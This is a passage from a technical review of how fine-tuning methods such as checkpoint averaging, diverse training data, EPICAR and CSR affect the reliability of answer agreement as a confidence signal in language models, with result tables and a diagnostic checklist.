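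The threshold is 1.16/√N for N samples, or about 0.18 for 40. Li and colleagues derived it from a significance test at the 5% level, treating the shares of the top two answers as independent. The shares aren't independent, because a sample that goes to one answer can't go to the other. If two answers split all the samples, the 5% threshold is 1.64/√N, and 1.16/√N corresponds to a significance level of about 12%. The rule may still work well in practice, but it is less strict than Li and colleagues intended.

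They compared the method with a fixed temperature for ten starting values between 0.1 and 1.0. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with 40 samples, vote accuracy averaged over the starting values rose from 51.8% to 53.2%, while accuracy at the best starting value rose only from 54.9% to 55.1%. The pattern was similar for other models, so the method mostly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen.

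The temperature adjustment would probably make agreement slightly less informative, because it makes samples more alike on questions where they disagree and less alike where they agree, which brings agreement rates closer together. The effect should be small, since the temperature can change by at most 0.2, and a user could avoid it by computing agreement from only the first five samples. Li and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the vote, and none of the temperature experiments tested how well agreement predicts correctness.

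### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

To combine the higher pass@k of early checkpoints with the higher pass@1 of late ones, Dang and colleagues averaged their weights:

w = ½ · w(early) + ½ · w(late)

This is a variant of WiSE-FT, an earlier technique for making fine-tuned models more accurate on data unlike their training set. WiSE-FT mixes the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones, whereas Dang and colleagues mixed them with the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch of fine-tuning. The mixed model is a single model of the usual size, so it takes no extra compute to run.

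Some mixtures of the early and last checkpoints had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 were tested, and equal shares were chosen. When each successive checkpoint of Gemma-2-2B was averaged with the early one, pass@1 and pass@k on GSM8K both rose throughout fine-tuning. On MATH500, the averaged Gemma model scored 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when one answer was chosen from many samples by majority vote or with a reward model. Its lead widened as the number of samples grew.

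Averaging had a different effect from raising the temperature, although it could in principle work the same way, since it shrinks weights that have grown too large. Averaging raised pass@1, while a higher temperature lowers it. In the histograms of success rates, averaging reduced both the mean error and the variance across problems, while a higher temperature reduced only the variance.

The averaged models were also better starting points for reinforcement learning. They reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the last checkpoint or an early checkpoint chosen for its peak pass@4. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had lost variety without losing coverage, averaging the last checkpoint with the one from epoch 3 improved both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME24.

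Averaging could reduce saturation, and perhaps reordering, by restoring variety. But Dang and colleagues did not measure calibration or AUROC, and they fine-tuned on solutions from a published collection rather than on the models' own.

Yeom and colleagues tested a case closer to RFT. As a baseline, they merged each STaR-trained model with the model it started from and chose the mixture that did best on accuracy and calibration. They measured confidence by the model's own judgment of its answer. Merging changed the AUROC of that measure by between −0.017 and +0.027. It raised accuracy for four of the six models and lowered it for two, with the largest gain for Qwen-3-1.7B (38.2% to 42.0%). These effects are small even though they picked the best mixture for each model. They didn't report agreement between sampled answers for the merged models, so the effect of weight averaging on agreement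 remains untested.

### Training data with more variety

Chen and colleagues cap the model's confidence, and Nguyen and colleagues mix solution types within each question, both to preserve variety during training. Other methods are meant to raise coverage by changing how the model produces its training solutions, but higher coverage is only loosely related to better discrimination.

Training on more varied data makes agreement more informative only if it adds variety mainly on the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model's most common answer has probability 0.95 on questions it gets right and 0.90 on questions it gets wrong, with the rest scattered over other answers. With ten samples, the AUROC of agreement is 0.65. If the training lowers both probabilities by 0.15, AUROC falls to 0.60. If it lowers them to 0.80 on the questions the model gets right and 0.50 on those it gets wrong,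 AUROC rises to 0.92.

Gurung and colleagues made the model choose an approach before writing each solution. In one method, Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches with a probability for each. In the other, GROOT, it builds a tree of the decisions a solver faces and picks several different paths through it, each giving one approach. The model then writes a solution for each approach, which is included in the prompt as a hidden instruction. The researchers remove the instruction, discard solutions that mention it, and apply the usual RFT filter.

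With four attempts per problem, GROOT found a correct program for 155 of 1,833 hard training problems, while independent sampling found one for 42. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on hard test problems from the same collection, each of which the starting model had solved at most twice in 64 tries.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
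| RFT, 4 independent samples | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| RFT, 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| RFT, 4 samples with GROOT | 3.5% | 14.1% | 30.5% |
| RFT, 4 samples with Verbalized Sampling | 4.1% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| GROOT, only the wrong solutions | 3.1% | 11.8% | 26.4% |
| Verbalized Sampling, only the wrong solutions | 3.3% | 12.5% | 29.1% |

Sampling the training data at a higher temperature, the easiest change, slightly more than made up the loss in pass@64. The two planning methods did much better, even when the researchers trained only on solutions that failed the tests. The researchers didn't count the extra planning call in the sampling budget, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the model trained on 64 independent samples used 16 times as many attempts.

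The wrong-only result shows that much of the improvement came from the variety of approaches. It also shows why coverage is an incomplete guide for a user who relies on agreement. On these problems, the best model is still wrong in about 96% of samples, so its most common answer is usually wrong, and agreement would be useful only if it stayed low. Different approaches may well go wrong in different ways, which would keep agreement low, but Gurung and colleagues didn't measure this. To do so, they would have had to decide when two programs count as the same answer, for example by comparing their outputs.

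*Don't Repeat Yourself* gets variety more simply, by showing the model its earlier attempts as it writes each new solution. The model writes five solutions to each problem, and each prompt after the first asks for a different approach. The solutions are not filtered for correctness. The control in the last column uses independent samples with the same fine-tuning procedure.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@100, before → after | Change in pass@100, control |
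|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | −3.4 points |

Training and testing used the same problems here, but the gains were similar when the model was trained on half of each set and tested on the other half. In that setup, adding a correctness filter, which turns the method into a form of RFT, raised pass@1 by 1.1 to 2.0 points. It left pass@100 about the same on two benchmarks and raised it by 3.2 points on DS-1000. Filtering for correctness can therefore keep coverage high if the samples vary enough before the filter.

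Across nine open models, those whose correct programs were most alike before training gained the most coverage, and some models with varied programs lost coverage. A model whose solutions RFT has made less varied would therefore be a natural candidate for this treatment. However, the treatment lowers pass@1, so some right answers become less frequent and probably have lower agreement. As in the example with ten samples, the AUROC of agreement could rise or fall depending on how much the wrong answers scatter. The experiments cover only programming tasks and include no test of agreement or calibration.

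### Wrong solutions as "no" examples

RFT and STaR throw away wrong samples, but EPICAR, a method from Yeom and colleagues, uses them to teach the model to judge its own answers.

1. The model samples several solutions to every training problem.
2. Each correct solution goes into the reasoning data, as in STaR. It also goes into a second set, where the model reads the problem and the solution and has to say whether the answer is correct. The target there is "yes".
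3. Each wrong solution goes only into the second set, with the target "no".
4. The developers shuffle the two sets together, fine-tune the model on both, and start the next round from the new model.

The procedure also forces each solution to end with an answer in the required format. Otherwise a sound solution with a missing bracket would be labeled "no", and the model would learn that good reasoning is wrong.

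EPICAR mainly aims to improve the verdict. On the MATH test set, the verdict's AUROC was higher after EPICAR than after STaR for all six models, including Qwen-3-8B (0.797 versus 0.710) and Qwen-3-1.7B (0.637 versus 0.430). It was also higher for all six on GSM8K, which none of the models trained on. The verdict's calibration error was lower after EPICAR than after STaR for four of the six models on MATH, but higher for four of the six on GSM8K. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a model to tell right answers from wrong ones without tying its probabilities to actual accuracy.

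They also measured the agreement rate on MATH-500. The table compares STaR with EPICAR, using 30 samples per problem.

| Model | Vote right | AUROC of agreement | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 4.4% → 3.4% | 0.664 → 0.648 | 0.092 → 0.127 |
| Llama-3-3B | 15.0% → 13.4% | 0.617 → 0.756 | 0.046 → 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6% → 24.8% | 0.739 → 0.772 | 0.053 → 0.040 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 48.8% → 53.0% | 0.752 → 0.775 | 0.117 → 0.090 |
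| Qwen-3-4B | 54.6% → 53.8% | 0.771 → 0.786 | 0.123 → 0.111 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.8% → 59.2% | 0.785 → 0.791 | 0.101 → 0.096 |

Agreement ranked answers better after EPICAR in five of the six models, but only the gain for Llama-3-3B is clearly larger than the sampling error. With ten samples, EPICAR was ahead in four models, and with five samples in only two. The effect on agreement is therefore much weaker than the effect on the verdict. This is expected, since the "no" examples in the training data don't directly make any wrong answer less likely and can affect the samples only because both tasks share the same weights.

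Yeom and colleagues also claim that EPICAR needs a third as many samples as STaR. With ten samples and a vote weighted by the verdict, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with EPICAR got 21.8% (Llama) and 58.0% (Qwen) of problems right. With STaR and a plain vote over 30 samples, they got 21.6% and 57.8%, so each difference is one problem out of 500. STaR is a weak baseline for Llama, which scored higher than either method before fine-tuning (23.6%, with a plain vote over 30 samples).

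### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Yu and colleagues target the agreement between wrong answers directly. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), is a form of reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each question. With an ordinary correctness reward, a wrong answer gets 0 whether the other wrong answers match it or not, so nothing discourages the model from repeating one error. CSR gives sample j the reward

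r = Q + λ · [Q · p + (1 − Q) · (1 − p)]

Here Q is 1 if the sample is right and 0 if it is wrong, p is the share of the other samples that give the same answer, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A right answer scores higher when more of the other samples match it, and a wrong answer scores higher when fewer do.

If a question has five right samples and three wrong ones, and λ = 1, each right sample matches four of the other seven and earns 1.57. Each wrong sample earns 0.71 if all three share one answer, and 1 if they all differ. When all eight samples are wrong, a correctness reward gives them all the same score, but CSR still gives higher rewards to wrong answers that no other sample shares.

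The second term can't replace the first. When Yu and colleagues trained on it alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because the model could get the reward by giving wrong answers that all differed. The full method therefore raises λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, as right answers become more common. But at 1.2, the same problem can occur on hard questions. If one sample is right and seven wrong ones all differ, the right sample gets 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2, so the update favours the wrong ones. With two right samples, each right one gets 1.17 and each wrong one can still get 1.2. A right answer always gets more only when at least three samples are right. This may have contributed to CSR's lower accuracy on HotpotQA, where Llama went from 18.8% to 27.0% with CSR and to 30.8% with the correctness reward alone.

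The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question sets, sampling 16 answers per question. The confidence score was exp(−semantic entropy), which is 1 when all the answers agree. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
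| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| | ECE | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| | ECE | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| | ECE | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The correctness reward alone barely changed the averages, so in this experiment CSR mostly improved the signal rather than repairing damage. The improvement carried over to the three sets the models hadn't trained on. It also held in 23 of 24 comparisons when Yu and colleagues computed confidence from the same samples in four other ways, so the samples themselves had become more informative.

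CSR had a smaller benefit on Traub and colleagues' measure, which combines accuracy and ranking. Compared with the correctness reward alone, CSR lowered it from 0.271 to 0.260 for Qwen and from 0.221 to 0.209 for Mistral, but only from 0.212 to 0.210 for Llama.

The AUROC values aren't comparable with those for a majority vote, because Yu and colleagues count a question as right only if at least half of its 16 samples are right. So every question labelled right has at least eight matching samples, which makes it easier to separate from questions labelled wrong.

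CSR is the only method here designed to break up repeated errors, the cause that more samples can't fix. But it uses reinforcement learning on short factual answers, and it can't simply be added to RFT because RFT's filter removes the wrong samples that CSR's second term acts on.

### Scores that don't depend on counting answers

A user can also leave the model alone and add information to the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each sample by a confidence score for that sample. With scores c(1) to c(m) for m samples, the weights are

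w(i) = exp(c(i)/T) / Σ exp(c(j)/T)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A very large T makes all the weights equal, as in a plain vote, and a T near zero hands the decision to the single most confident sample. The researchers tuned T on a tenth of the data.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. By one calculation, a plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but a vote that counts right samples twice as heavily needs fewer than ten.

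Real scores are much less reliable than that. In tests with nine instruction-tuned models on four benchmarks, the best score was the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct. On average, ten samples weighted by this score were as accurate as about 18.6 unweighted ones. Weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms when both methods used ten samples, and by 1.6% when both used five. The score with the lowest calibration error saved the fewest samples (10%, against 46% for the best score). It was also the worst at telling right from wrong samples of the same question.

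Althoubi's results are less encouraging. He compared weighted with plain voting in 280 combinations of settings, and weighting didn't beat the plain vote in any of them after he corrected for the number of tests. The two findings can both be true. A relative gain of 1% on a benchmark where the model is right half the time is about half a percentage point, or two or three problems out of 500. A gain that small can show up in an average over many models and datasets, but it wouldn't be statistically significant in any single comparison after a correction for 280 tests. Some of Althoubi's models also had fewer questions on which a vote could change the outcome.

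Evidence from models trained on their own correct solutions supports the same conclusion as Althoubi's. Yeom and colleagues weighted the votes of their STaR models by the model's own verdict. With 30 samples, this raised vote accuracy for three of the six models and lowered it for the other three, by at most 1.4 points. The winning answer's share of the total weight had a higher AUROC as a confidence score than the plain agreement rate for five of the six models, but the gains were below 0.02 except for Llama-3-1B.

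This share saturates just as the agreement rate does. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer and the model assigns each a confidence of 0.2, that answer's share is 1. The average confidence of 0.2 would have been a warning, but dividing by the total removes it. Checking the average confidence as well as the share would therefore help catch repeated errors.

Another option is to train a model to state its confidence. CalibSFT (2026) does this by fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself. Yu and colleagues compared CSR with two reinforcement-learning methods of this kind, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. Compared with semantic entropy before training, RLCR lowered average calibration error for all three models but also lowered their AUROC. Rewarding Doubt raised AUROC for Llama and Mistral and lowered it for Qwen. Mistral trained with Rewarding Doubt also declined to answer 34.5%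 of the HotpotQA questions, which counted as errors. Yu and colleagues scored these two methods on one greedy answer per question, so the comparison isn't exact. They found that an RLCR-trained Llama model stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer.

A second model can help when the first one is consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues tested a cross-model probe on these self-consistent errors. It combines a classifier on the first model's activations with evidence from the activations of the second model, which reads the same question and answer. This makes sense because the second model in their test seldom repeated the first one's errors. The probe doesn't need the samples to disagree, so it can be used even when agreement is saturated, but it needs the weights of both models and labelled answers for training. Tan and colleagues didn't test it on a model before and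 after fine-tuning.

### A check for a fine-tuned model

Whichever repair a developer chooses, a direct comparison of the model before and after training shows whether it is needed and whether it worked.

1. Take several hundred questions with known answers that were in neither model's training data. Sample both models with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples, and record the majority answer and its agreement rate.
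2. Count the questions on which every sample gives the same wrong answer, as a share of all questions.
3. Compute the AUROC of agreement with ties counting half, first on all questions and then only on those that both models got right or both got wrong.
4. Compute accuracy at a fixed answering rate, such as the three quarters of questions with the highest agreement, and break ties at random.

The count in step 2 distinguishes cases that have similar drops in AUROC. AUROC fell by 0.16 in the sharpening example and 0.19 in the changed-mix example, but the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 0.2% to 17% in the first and fell from 13% to about 10% in the second. The sharpened model needs either a repair that restores variety in its answers or more samples per question. The other model has improved, and detecting its remaining errors requires a different score, such as a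 second model's judgement.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with several times as many samples shows how much of a fall in AUROC comes from ties. With 500 questions, half of them answered correctly, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.02, so a drop of 0.03 could be chance. If about 10% of those questions get unanimous wrong answers, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 percentage points.
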